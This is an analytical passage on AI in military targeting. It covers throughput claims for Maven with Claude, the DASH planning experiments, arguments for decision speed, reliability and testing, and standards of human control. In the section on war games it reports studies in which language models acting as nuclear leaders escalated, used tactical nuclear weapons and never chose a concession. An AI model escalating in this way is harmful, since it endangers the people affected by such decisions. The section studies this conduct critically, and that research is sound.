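Steckler cites the best-known throughput figures, which come from an official at the same geospatial agency. American forces had processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) raised this to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000.

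These figures are claims about capacity. The number of targets American forces struck is more reliable because it is an official count, although hitting a target does not always destroy it. They struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, which is 7 percent of the claimed capacity. Some of the gap is expected, since processing a target includes deciding not to attack it.

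The pace also fell. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Manson puts the total at about 6,000 after ten days. That leaves roughly 7,000 for the next 28 days, or 250 a day, down from 600 a day over the first ten. The software presumably did not slow down, so something else must have set the limit by then, perhaps a shortage of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting. The first day's total is also poor evidence of fast processing, because planners could have prepared much of the target list long before the war.

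If the official's figures are right, the older process could not have kept up with this campaign, because at 100 targets a day it would have produced only 3,800 in 38 days. Computer vision alone, at 1,000 a day, would have been roughly enough even for the opening day. The campaign is therefore some evidence that American forces needed the first increase in capacity, but nothing in the strike counts suggests they needed the second.

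Maven's supporters also cite a comparison of staff sizes. According to CSET, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. This saves labour, and an army could use the saving to work faster or to make its headquarters smaller and harder to find. But the 20 people were working in an exercise and the 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq, and staff in an exercise have fewer interruptions.

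### Measured planning speed: the DASH experiments

The best measurements concern planning. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software developers built planning tools and the Air Force compared their results with its own staff's work. The Air Force claimed that the tools in the first experiment increased speed sevenfold and made no more mistakes than people did.

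DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July, tested how well software could choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Six company teams and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general on the project as saying that people without the tools produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. At those rates, the software produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

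He added that not all of the software's plans would work. The errors were subtle, like choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) instead describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both accounts can be right, because people's plans fail too. The department also mentions a case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90 percent.

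If three of ten plans don't work, the set is not much use until somebody finds those three. If an expert needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three themselves. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and checking one tool's output at that rate would take over eight days of nonstop work. In practice, an officer would look only at the few plans the software ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine the decision.

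DASH 3, in September, used harder problems, such as protecting a drifting navy ship or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

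The difference in quality is less impressive than it looks because it compares the best of several tools with people in general. The account also doesn't state how many plans each percentage is based on. Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the Air Force deliberately gave the participants problems outside their normal training. They had an hour, about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and unclassified substitutes for their usual data. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

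The company behind the 97 percent had also reworked every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use, and the minute does not include that preparation. In a war, where the facts change daily, a person or another program would have to keep redoing this work. Weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, was also largely missing, apart from effects such as airfield closures that the organisers added by hand.

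DASH 3 is good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people under pressure, and that the drafts can be good when the data are clean. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the drafts "about 80% solutions". Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, generating plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by only 7 percent.

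In a smaller test, officers on a staff course used AI to war-game their plans, playing them out against an imagined enemy to find weaknesses. Small Wars Journal reports that two groups with AI completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while groups without it completed one or two each. The groups with AI therefore averaged four and a half turns each, which is a useful gain, but more turns help only if the officers learn something from each one.

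### The argument for speed

Advocates of automation rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it usually has this form:

1. The side with the shorter decision cycle acts first.
2. The side that acts first wins the engagement.
3. The side that wins more engagements wins the war.
4. Therefore armed forces should automate as much of the cycle as they can.

The side with the shorter cycle may still act second if the other side starts earlier. If an army with a 20-minute cycle notices its enemy 15 minutes before an army with a 7.4-minute cycle notices anything, the slower army still fires 2.4 minutes earlier. Automation often improves detection too, but software cannot find a gun that its crew has hidden well, and an army may gain more from better camouflage than from a faster headquarters.

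Acting first wins an engagement only if the target is the right one and is still there, as the 2003 strike aimed at Saddam Hussein showed. But a slow strike on a moving target is often useless. Suppose a missile launcher is equally likely to drive off at any moment in the 30 minutes after it appears. A 20-minute cycle would reach a third of such launchers before they left, and a 7.4-minute cycle would reach three-quarters. Removing the four-minute approval from the shorter cycle would raise its share to 89 percent.

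Against launchers, the first large cut in time is very valuable, and further cuts help less. Removing approval would catch about 13 more launchers out of 100. Whether that is worth it depends on how many tractors and fuel lorries the approving officer would have spared. Against a bunker, which doesn't move, the same time savings gain almost nothing.

The step from winning engagements to winning wars is the weakest. Steckler argues that AI made American strikes on Iran much faster and more numerous but did not bring strategic success, and compares this with Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of sorties were a notoriously poor measure of success. Jon Bateman, Manson's interviewer and a former Pentagon official, makes a similar comparison with the body counts of earlier wars. Manson adds that Russia misjudged Ukraine's will to fight in 2022, a mistake that faster targeting would not have corrected.

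The U.S. Department of War's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships* reports that Admiral Cooper told senators his forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days and reduced Iran's ability to project power. This official reply does not answer Steckler's objection, because a force can achieve its military objectives while its government fails to get the settlement it wanted. But the objection does not show that speed was useless either, since nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone.

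Winning engagements does more to win a war when the defender only has to hold out. Manson describes an American idea called "hellscape", in which large numbers of autonomous and other craft would delay a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for about a month while more forces arrive and diplomats negotiate. Each landing ship the defenders sink early would add directly to that delay.

The argument supports automating the slow and routine steps, but it doesn't establish which steps need judgment. Someone can therefore accept all three premises without concluding that armies should automate everything. In the 20-minute example, the headquarters could let its officer take ten minutes over each approval instead of four and still finish in 13.4 minutes, making it both faster and more careful than before.

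Armies can also make decisions early instead of making them fast. Burak Oktenli's *The Hour That Worked* (RUSI, 2026) gives the example of the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very heavy bombs on two of the sites in about 25 minutes. Over the preceding years, planners had settled which bombs to use and how many to drop on each site, so the crews had little left to decide. Oktenli contrasts this with the much larger campaign of 2026, and blames its compressed targeting cycle for the failure to catch out-of-date information before the strike on a school in Minab.

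Oktenli accepts that a few fixed sites watched for years are easier to handle than thousands of targets, and that armies cannot plan most operations step by step. He asks only that people check the data at some point in every operation, and that others can inspect that check afterwards. This seems reasonable for buildings, which stay put while someone checks whether the intelligence is current, but it is harder to do for a truck that appeared five minutes ago. Planners could still decide in advance where crews may attack trucks and what they must see first.

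### Missile and drone defence

The argument for speed is strongest when a weapon is already on its way. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second that comes over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship arrives in 90 seconds. A four-minute approval would take too long, as would the whole 7.4-minute cycle, and a defender who doesn't fire in time loses the engagement. Saving the crew is reason enough to decide faster, whether or not winning engagements wins wars.

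A Shahed drone is slow, covering three kilometres a minute, so if microphones pick it up 60 kilometres from a city, even a 20-minute decision cycle is just about short enough. But if 84 arrive together, one officer spending four minutes on each would need more than five and a half hours. Defenders therefore need high throughput against a mass of slow drones, rather than the short time per target they need against a fast missile. They can get much of that throughput without autonomous weapons, by closing the airspace and authorising gun crews in advance to fire at anything that looks and sounds like a Shahed.

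Armed forces have automated ships' guns such as Phalanx and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* finds that most autonomous weapons so far have served tactical defence. He notes that tactical defence can also support an offensive, since an invading army needs protection from drones too. He considers it unsettled whether autonomy will favour attackers or defenders overall, because the technology that improves air defence can also produce swarms to overwhelm it.

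None of this does much to support automating attacks on trucks and buildings. In missile defence, the defender must act before the missile arrives or be hit. An attacker can usually wait, at the risk of losing the target.

### When both sides speed up

Suppose a drone hits a border post by accident, and the two governments need half an hour on a hotline to establish what happened. Meanwhile, each side answers the other's latest strike after one decision cycle. If both have 20-minute cycles, there is one retaliatory strike before the governments establish what happened. With 7.4-minute cycles there are four, and with 20-second cycles about 90.

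*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this danger to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to each other and prices collapsed within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel some of the trades, but a missile strike can't be undone.

The border example assumes that each side retaliates as soon as it can, but no government has to. Leaders with fast systems could use the extra minutes to find out what happened. But each side may fear that the other will not wait, especially if a first strike could destroy its own ability to retaliate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the extreme form of this dilemma, automated nuclear systems. Optimists argue that because hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave so little time to respond, automation could preserve a country's ability to retaliate and so deter an attack. Pessimists reply that automating such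 systems is itself highly dangerous. Very few scholars want to automate the use of nuclear weapons.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers such automation unlikely, but lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation as ways AI could make people more likely to choose war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also describes concern about "flash wars", but finds that perceived escalation risk is unlikely to depend on which side has the better AI. This finding is somewhat reassuring about an AI gap between rivals, but it doesn't establish what happens when both sides act quickly.

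War games with language models offer some evidence, as in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both players moved at the same time each turn, choosing from a list that ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each move a score that the models did not see. Scores for using tactical nuclear weapons started at 450, threatening a strategic nuclear strike scored 850, and full nuclear war scored 1,000.

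Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175, a level of nuclear posturing, in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Claude's peak stayed around 850 in both types of game. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

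This is weaker evidence that time pressure causes escalation than it looks, because the deadlines were part of scenarios that also had different stories and stakes. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects. The deadlines also did not shorten the decision cycle. The models went through the same stages of reflection and forecasting each turn with or without a deadline, but in games with one, a player who was behind would soon have lost for good. Newer models have since replaced all three, so their particular scores are of little use for judging current systems.

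Other games have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave that side an explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so the results give reason to doubt, but do not disprove, the statement in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that such systems consistently recommend more aggressive actions than human strategists.

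Researchers have at least three explanations for the escalation in earlier games. Payne suspects it comes from the way companies train models on people's ratings of their answers. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie call this hypothesis "eminently reasonable", but they also point to the texts the models learn from, which are full of deterrence theory and coercion. League and Dawson suspect the escalation comes from the goals that the games set. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a list of moves. The same design could test the effect of speed if the researchers also varied how many moves each side can make before it learns whether the other's last strike was an accident.

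## Reliability when sensors, software and weapons depend on one another

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines failure as any loss of intended function, "actual or perceived", or any inability to perform as designed. The definition covers failures as different as a drone hitting a border post by accident and a drone losing its signal and dropping into a field. The directive lists jamming, decoys, coding errors, cyberattacks, supply chain tampering and human error among the causes, so a drone that dives into a plywood decoy tank has failed even if nothing on board broke.

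### Missing the target and hitting the wrong one

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It is narrower than mission failure, because a drone that misses its target has failed its mission but usually has not caused an unintended engagement.

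Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which rules out avoiding them simply by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Designers often have to choose between more unintended engagements and more missed targets. Suppose a drone's software scores how much each vehicle looks like a military truck, and the drone attacks anything above a threshold. Shown 100 military trucks and 100 farm lorries, it attacks 90 of the trucks and 12 of the lorries. With a stricter threshold, it attacks only three lorries, but also only 65 trucks.

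A weapon can also work perfectly and still hit the wrong thing. If a clerk swaps two digits in a set of coordinates, the missile flies accurately to the wrong place and can destroy somebody's house. Testing the missile would never reveal this fault, because the fault is in the network that supplied the coordinates.

### Five steps at 98 percent

Suppose five steps lie between a sighting and a commander's target list: detecting the object, classifying it, matching it with other reports, fixing its coordinates and checking them against a map of protected sites. Suppose also that each step is right 98 percent of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. At the 5,000 targets a day that an official claimed for Maven with Claude, about 480 would contain at least one error.

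American forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, of which about 33 would contain an error at the same rate. Not all such errors lead to wrong strikes. Some are harmless, like recording the wrong model of tank, others only let a real target escape, and people catch some of them. A final check that found nine errors in ten would reduce the 480 targets with errors to 48. Without such a check, each step would have to be right 99.6 percent of the time for 98 percent of targets to be free of errors.

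Whether the five steps fail independently has much less effect on the average number of targets with an error than on how the errors are spread over time and between units. If all five steps always failed on the same targets, 100 targets a day would have an error, and if they never failed on the same target, 500 would.

### One fault that reaches every unit

Now suppose that one of the five steps errs only on the day after a faulty software update, when it gets every target wrong. This happens one day in 50, so the step is right 98 percent of the time. On the other 49 days, the other four steps produce about 388 targets with an error. On the day after the update, all 5,000 targets have one. The average is still 480 a day, but a commander who had watched the system for a month might have had no warning.

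Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables both a system and its backup. Backups help less against such faults than their own failure rates suggest. Two navigation systems that each fail on 2 percent of flights would both fail on about four flights in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But if one in ten of each system's failures comes from something that disables both, such as an error in a shared map, both fail on about 23 flights in 10,000.

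A wrong database entry works the same way. If an old record lists a clinic as a barracks, an analyst, a lawyer and a drone crew may all check the target against that record, so their three checks protect against the error no better than one. The out-of-date information behind the Minab strike has made this danger familiar.

A shared component can also spread a fault to every weapon that uses it. According to CSIS's study of AI-enabled warfare in Ukraine, The Fourth Law makes a small guidance module, consisting of a camera and a computer board, that dozens of manufacturers fit to their FPV drones. If Russian soldiers found a camouflage pattern that broke the module's lock on a vehicle, drones from all those manufacturers would start missing, though one correction from the company could then fix them all.

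The US Army is making a similar trade-off in its new command network, Next Generation Command and Control. In June 2026, it settled on a common data layer, with Anduril leading the work and Palantir as a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the network joins more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Forty applications form 780 pairs, and a common layer should remove many of the errors that arise when each pair exchanges data in its own way, but it also means that a wrong entry can spread quickly to every screen.

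An army can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing each update to a tenth of its units first. The other nine-tenths then have to wait, which leaves them vulnerable for longer if the update counters a new kind of jamming. Another precaution is to keep a backup that doesn't depend on the software. At the army's exercise at Fort Irwin in California in the summer of 2026, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the network. Others kept whiteboard maps beside their tablets because they were still learning to use the tablets, but the maps would also still work after a faulty update.

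### The 70 to 80 percent figure from Ukraine

The best-known evidence that software makes drones more reliable comes from the same CSIS study, published in March 2025. It found that autonomous navigation raised drones' success in engaging targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

Much of the gain from terminal guidance comes in the last few hundred metres of flight. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, but terminal guidance lets a pilot lock on from about a kilometre away. After lock-on, delay in the pilot's video also no longer matters.

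The figures are rough. CSIS based the study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell guidance systems, rather than on a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. The study summarises the gain as three to four times, which fits a rise from 20 percent but not one from 10. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so guidance would only roughly double their success.

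It also finds that one or two guided drones per target can often do what used to take eight or nine. This is consistent with the large gain for ordinary crews, since a crew needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12 percent success rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

These figures also define success fairly loosely, counting drones that only damage a tank. Crews expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily the thin armour at the back.

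In August 2026 Steckler was still relying on the 2025 figure, although jammers, decoys and guidance software had changed by then. He also reports that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting them, which suggests that piloting skill still matters despite advances in guidance.

None of these numbers measures unintended engagements. Suppose pilots choose the wrong vehicle in five of every 100 launches. If 15 percent of drones get through, 100 launches hit about 14 right targets and fewer than one wrong one. If better guidance raises that share to 75 percent, they hit about 71 right targets and nearly four wrong ones. Wrong hits rise fivefold even though the pilots' choices are no worse. But a commander who wanted only those 14 targets could stop after about 20 launches, and would hit no more wrong vehicles than before. Whether better guidance endangers bystanders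 therefore depends partly on whether commanders use it to save drones or to hit more targets.

### Faults in American trials

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat ran into its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers pulled him out.

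Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, cites an anonymous person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error. The problems included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. If this is right, the boat and the software could each have passed their own tests and still failed when joined. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers, L3Harris, which said it stood behind its product's safety.

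The Army found security problems in its new command network. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries a Reuters account of an internal memo of 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype. He wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open any application or data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log this. One outside application had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 that still needed assessment.

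The memo describes weaknesses that could make the network unreliable, but it does not report an actual attack. An intruder who entered the network undetected could move a target or delete a friendly unit on the map, and without logs nobody could trace the change to its source.

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already fixed the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the process for finding and reducing such risks. Anduril had also reported a successful test that month, in which howitzer crews using the prototype fired in seconds while crews on the old system struggled with delays. That result doesn't contradict the memo, since a fast network can still be insecure.

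By August 2026, officials told Axios, every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before joining the network. They said monitoring tools had recently detected odd behaviour in one application and cut it off automatically while investigators looked into it. This is a real improvement on a system without logs, although the evidence comes from the officials who run the programme. Cutting off an application also takes it away from the soldiers who depend on it. Accepting that certain loss to avoid a possible hidden error is probably right for a targeting tool, but may not be for one that warns of incoming drones.

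Safeguards can cause failures of their own. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to replace this with a single login.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Several kinds of error had already combined to cause deaths during the invasion of Iraq. American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft. Between those incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, damaging the radar but hurting no one.

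British investigators found that the Patriot's computer, using criteria that were too broad, had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not consult the wider air picture, and they had about a minute to decide. Each problem might have been harmless on its own.

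The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million, which is often enough to shoot down a few aircraft over several million observations. The batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the whole campaign, so even a very low rate of false alarms was high relative to the threat.

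The board also found that the identification equipment had performed poorly in training exercises before the war. Testing had revealed the weakness, but nobody had fixed it.

### How the Pentagon tests such systems

Verification checks whether a weapon meets its specification, and validation checks whether that specification suits the job. For example, a drone might pass verification by recognising 95 percent of the trucks in a set of photographs, as its contract requires. Validation might then show that the photographs were of clean trucks in the open, while the enemy parks its trucks under netting.

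Engineers run developmental tests while they can still change the design. In later operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon. Steckler explains that US law requires field testing under realistic combat conditions by "typical military users". Directive 3000.09 also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to work against adaptive adversaries. To test this, one team of soldiers might play the enemy, discover that the drone ignores vehicles under smoke, and use smoke everywhere the next day. A fixed set of recordings is not enough because the recorded enemy cannot adapt. Testers also have to look for unintended behaviour that can emerge when several programs interact.

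Any change made after the first operational trial needs new tests to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive describes a weapon in terms of "operating states", such as searching, attacking or returning home, and a table of which state can follow which. If an update allows a drone that has lost its link to go from returning home to searching for a target, the table has changed, and the drone may need a complete new operational test.

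The armed services also have to monitor weapons in use for changes in their design or surroundings. A drone trained in summer may need more testing before it operates in snow, even if its code hasn't changed.

### Learned software and frequent updates

These rules suit software that engineers write as explicit instructions. An engineer who changes ten lines can read them and decide which tests to repeat. Retraining recognition software, by contrast, may change millions of internal numbers at once. The table of operating states stays the same, since the drone still goes from searching to attacking when it recognises a truck, but the objects it recognises as trucks have changed. The directive requires appropriate tests after any change, but its clearest trigger for a complete retest would not cover this one.

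Retraining software to fix one fault can also cause another. Steckler cites work on self-driving cars in which developers trained the software on crash data, which made the cars swerve so hard that they crashed more often.

It takes many trials to show that errors are rare. If a drone makes no wrong attack in *n* independent trials, its developers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 opportunities, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Each new version restarts the count unless they can show that the old results still apply, so a release every two weeks could require more than 200 trials a day.

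Simulation can provide enough test runs, and the directive calls for automated tools wherever feasible. But a simulated battlefield contains only what its programmers thought to include, and the drone's designers often thought of the same things. If neither group imagined a tractor towing a field gun, 3,000 simulated runs without a failure are no evidence that the drone would handle one correctly.

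The directive also requires developers to demonstrate, before a weapon is fielded, that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, because a weapon that nobody can correct is dangerous too, but it produces more versions to test. The number of versions may rise further as AI writes more military code. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on such work took effect on 8 September.

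Even traditional systems have had trouble after updates. THAAD, an American missile defence system that began testing in 1995 and reached the field in 2008, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020, according to Steckler.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The directive gives much of this work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director's office oversees standards for realistic trials, checks whether the weapons it monitors have met them, and directs much of the retesting after the first trial.

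In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says that redundant and non-essential functions hinder the rapid fielding of the best systems. It limits the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office previously had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians.

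That is a cut of about half. Steckler puts it at nearly 74 percent, which matches neither the total nor the 63 percent fall in civilian staff, perhaps because he also counts contractors. He reports an 80 percent budget cut, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites the same figure in *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing*. Her office also objects that the testing office has dropped programmes from its oversight list, including a new Army assault aircraft meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters.

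The armed services run most weapons trials themselves, so the cut did not end testing. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. A second opinion from people who do not depend on the programme's success is still worth having, because a service that has promised Congress a new drone by spring has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

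Later evidence is less reassuring. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the reorganisation at Congress's request. According to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the GAO report linked the staff cuts to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Troops can often work around a fault, for example by not flying a drone in rain, but only if somebody has found it and told them.

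In August 2026 the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, leaving outsiders less able to check for themselves how reliable weapons are (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The department says cuts to its testing office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, has archived older reports and oversight lists.

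### Testing as delay and as a reason for trust

The case against long testing is strongest in wartime, because soldiers fight without a useful weapon for every week it spends on a test range. Testing also takes 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, according to a RAND estimate cited by Steckler. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a memo in November 2026 to shorten approvals in the United States for weapons that shoot down drones.

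A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when a new system fails at the front, "we simply stop using it." This policy is reasonable when a cheap drone falls into a field, because the unit loses only a few hundred dollars and a few hours. It works much less well for unintended engagements, because the drone may already have killed a family or the unit's own medics by the time the unit stops using it. The policy also depends on people noticing the failure, and they may not notice if a command program ranks targets slightly wrong.

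Rushed programs have also had delays. Lockheed told Congress that THAAD's early test failures came from rushed development and poor quality control. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade drones quickly after limited testing, and they struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Long testing doesn't guarantee reliability either. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew within about a year of its 2012 contract, then spent six years in development and assessment before it was ready for operations. Accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, and the Navy decided to give it up in 2024.

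The disagreement is over how likely a serious fault is, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a new interceptor would save two lives a week, and four weeks of testing would find a fault, if there is one, that would otherwise kill 20 people. Waiting four weeks would lose eight lives, so testing is worthwhile only if it saves more than eight on average. It would save five if the chance of such a fault is one in four, and ten if the chance is one in two. Nobody knows the chance precisely before testing, so people who trust the developer and people who don't will reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

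Defenders of testing also argue that soldiers will not use systems they do not trust. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, but good test results would have been another way to persuade the captain. Approving a weapon quickly gains nothing if troops then leave it unused. Former directors of the testing office warn of the opposite problem, that troops will trust the new weapons and find that they "fail when it matters most".

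Steckler concludes that the amount of testing should depend on the system, with years for an advanced fighter and quick field trials for expendable drones. But a $300 guidance module that dozens of manufacturers use, or a free update to a map that every brigade shares, deserves more testing than its price alone suggests, because a single fault would affect all of them at once.

### A fair comparison with people

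Advocates of autonomy reply, correctly, that people make mistakes too. Tired pilots misidentify vehicles, and crews sometimes trust a machine too readily. But a fair comparison between a machine and people requires more than the hit rate of each. Suppose experienced pilots and a program judge the same 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, from the same video and with the same time to decide.

| | Military vehicles attacked, out of 100 | Other vehicles attacked, out of 900 |
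|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 60 | 9 |
| Software, normal setting | 90 | 18 |
| Software, stricter setting | 75 | 9 |

At its normal setting, the software finds 50% more military vehicles than the pilots but attacks twice as many other vehicles, so its maker and a critic could each cite a figure that suits them. At the stricter setting, it attacks the same number of other vehicles as the pilots and finds 15 more military vehicles, so on these invented figures it is better. Holding one kind of error equal is the only way to see this without first deciding how many more military vehicles the software must find to justify attacking one more farm lorry.

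The comparison should also include the arrangement armies would actually use, which is often a person working with the software. It should count total harm as well as error rates. If the software has half the pilots' error rate but makes ten times as many attacks, it will hit five times as many wrong targets.

Averages would still hide how differently human and software mistakes cluster. A new decoy will fool some of a hundred pilots, who differ in training and sleep, but a hundred drones with the same software may all attack it, or all attack the same unusual make of ambulance. A fair trial would therefore include rare and deliberately deceptive cases and record how many pilots or drones fail on each. It should also measure how long it takes to correct mistakes. Software may do better here, because engineers who learn of the ambulance error can correct every drone within days, while retraining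 thousands of pilots could take months.

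## Human judgment over weapons that act through a network

Armed forces often respond to concerns about targeting software by saying that a person makes the final decision. This claim can mean several things, and a system that meets one standard of human control can fail another.

### Four notions of control

With a human in the loop, someone must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, someone can watch an engagement and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises engagements. These terms describe a person's opportunity to act, regardless of what she knows or how long she has to decide.

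The US standard, set by Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." At United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018, American diplomats said that no single level suits every weapon. A commander may exercise judgment hours before a shot, by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on. This flexibility lets one rule cover both a torpedo and a swarm, but the directive sets no minimum level of judgment, so outsiders can hardly tell when a weapon falls short.

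The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and many governments took it up. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely through two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. If a commander wants to spare schools, the system has to behave differently once a barracks becomes a school. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. The "system" includes staff and procedures as well as machines, and neither condition requires a person to approve every shot.

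"Controllability", the newest of the four terms, comes from NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 that also ordered a rewrite of the directive. In ordinary engineering usage, a controllable system is one that people can steer and interrupt. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles use "governable" for a similar property, meaning that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Being able to stop a system helps only if someone has a reason to do so and enough time.

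Suppose a radar-guided gun protects an airfield from drones. The commander has closed the airspace, and a sergeant can stop the gun at any moment. The gun fires without human approval at anything small and fast that crosses the fence, but holds its fire if a transponder identifies a medical helicopter. Nobody is in the loop, but the commander has chosen the place, the hours and the kind of target, the gun responds to the fact she cares about most, and she understands how it works. This arrangement plausibly meets the other three standards.

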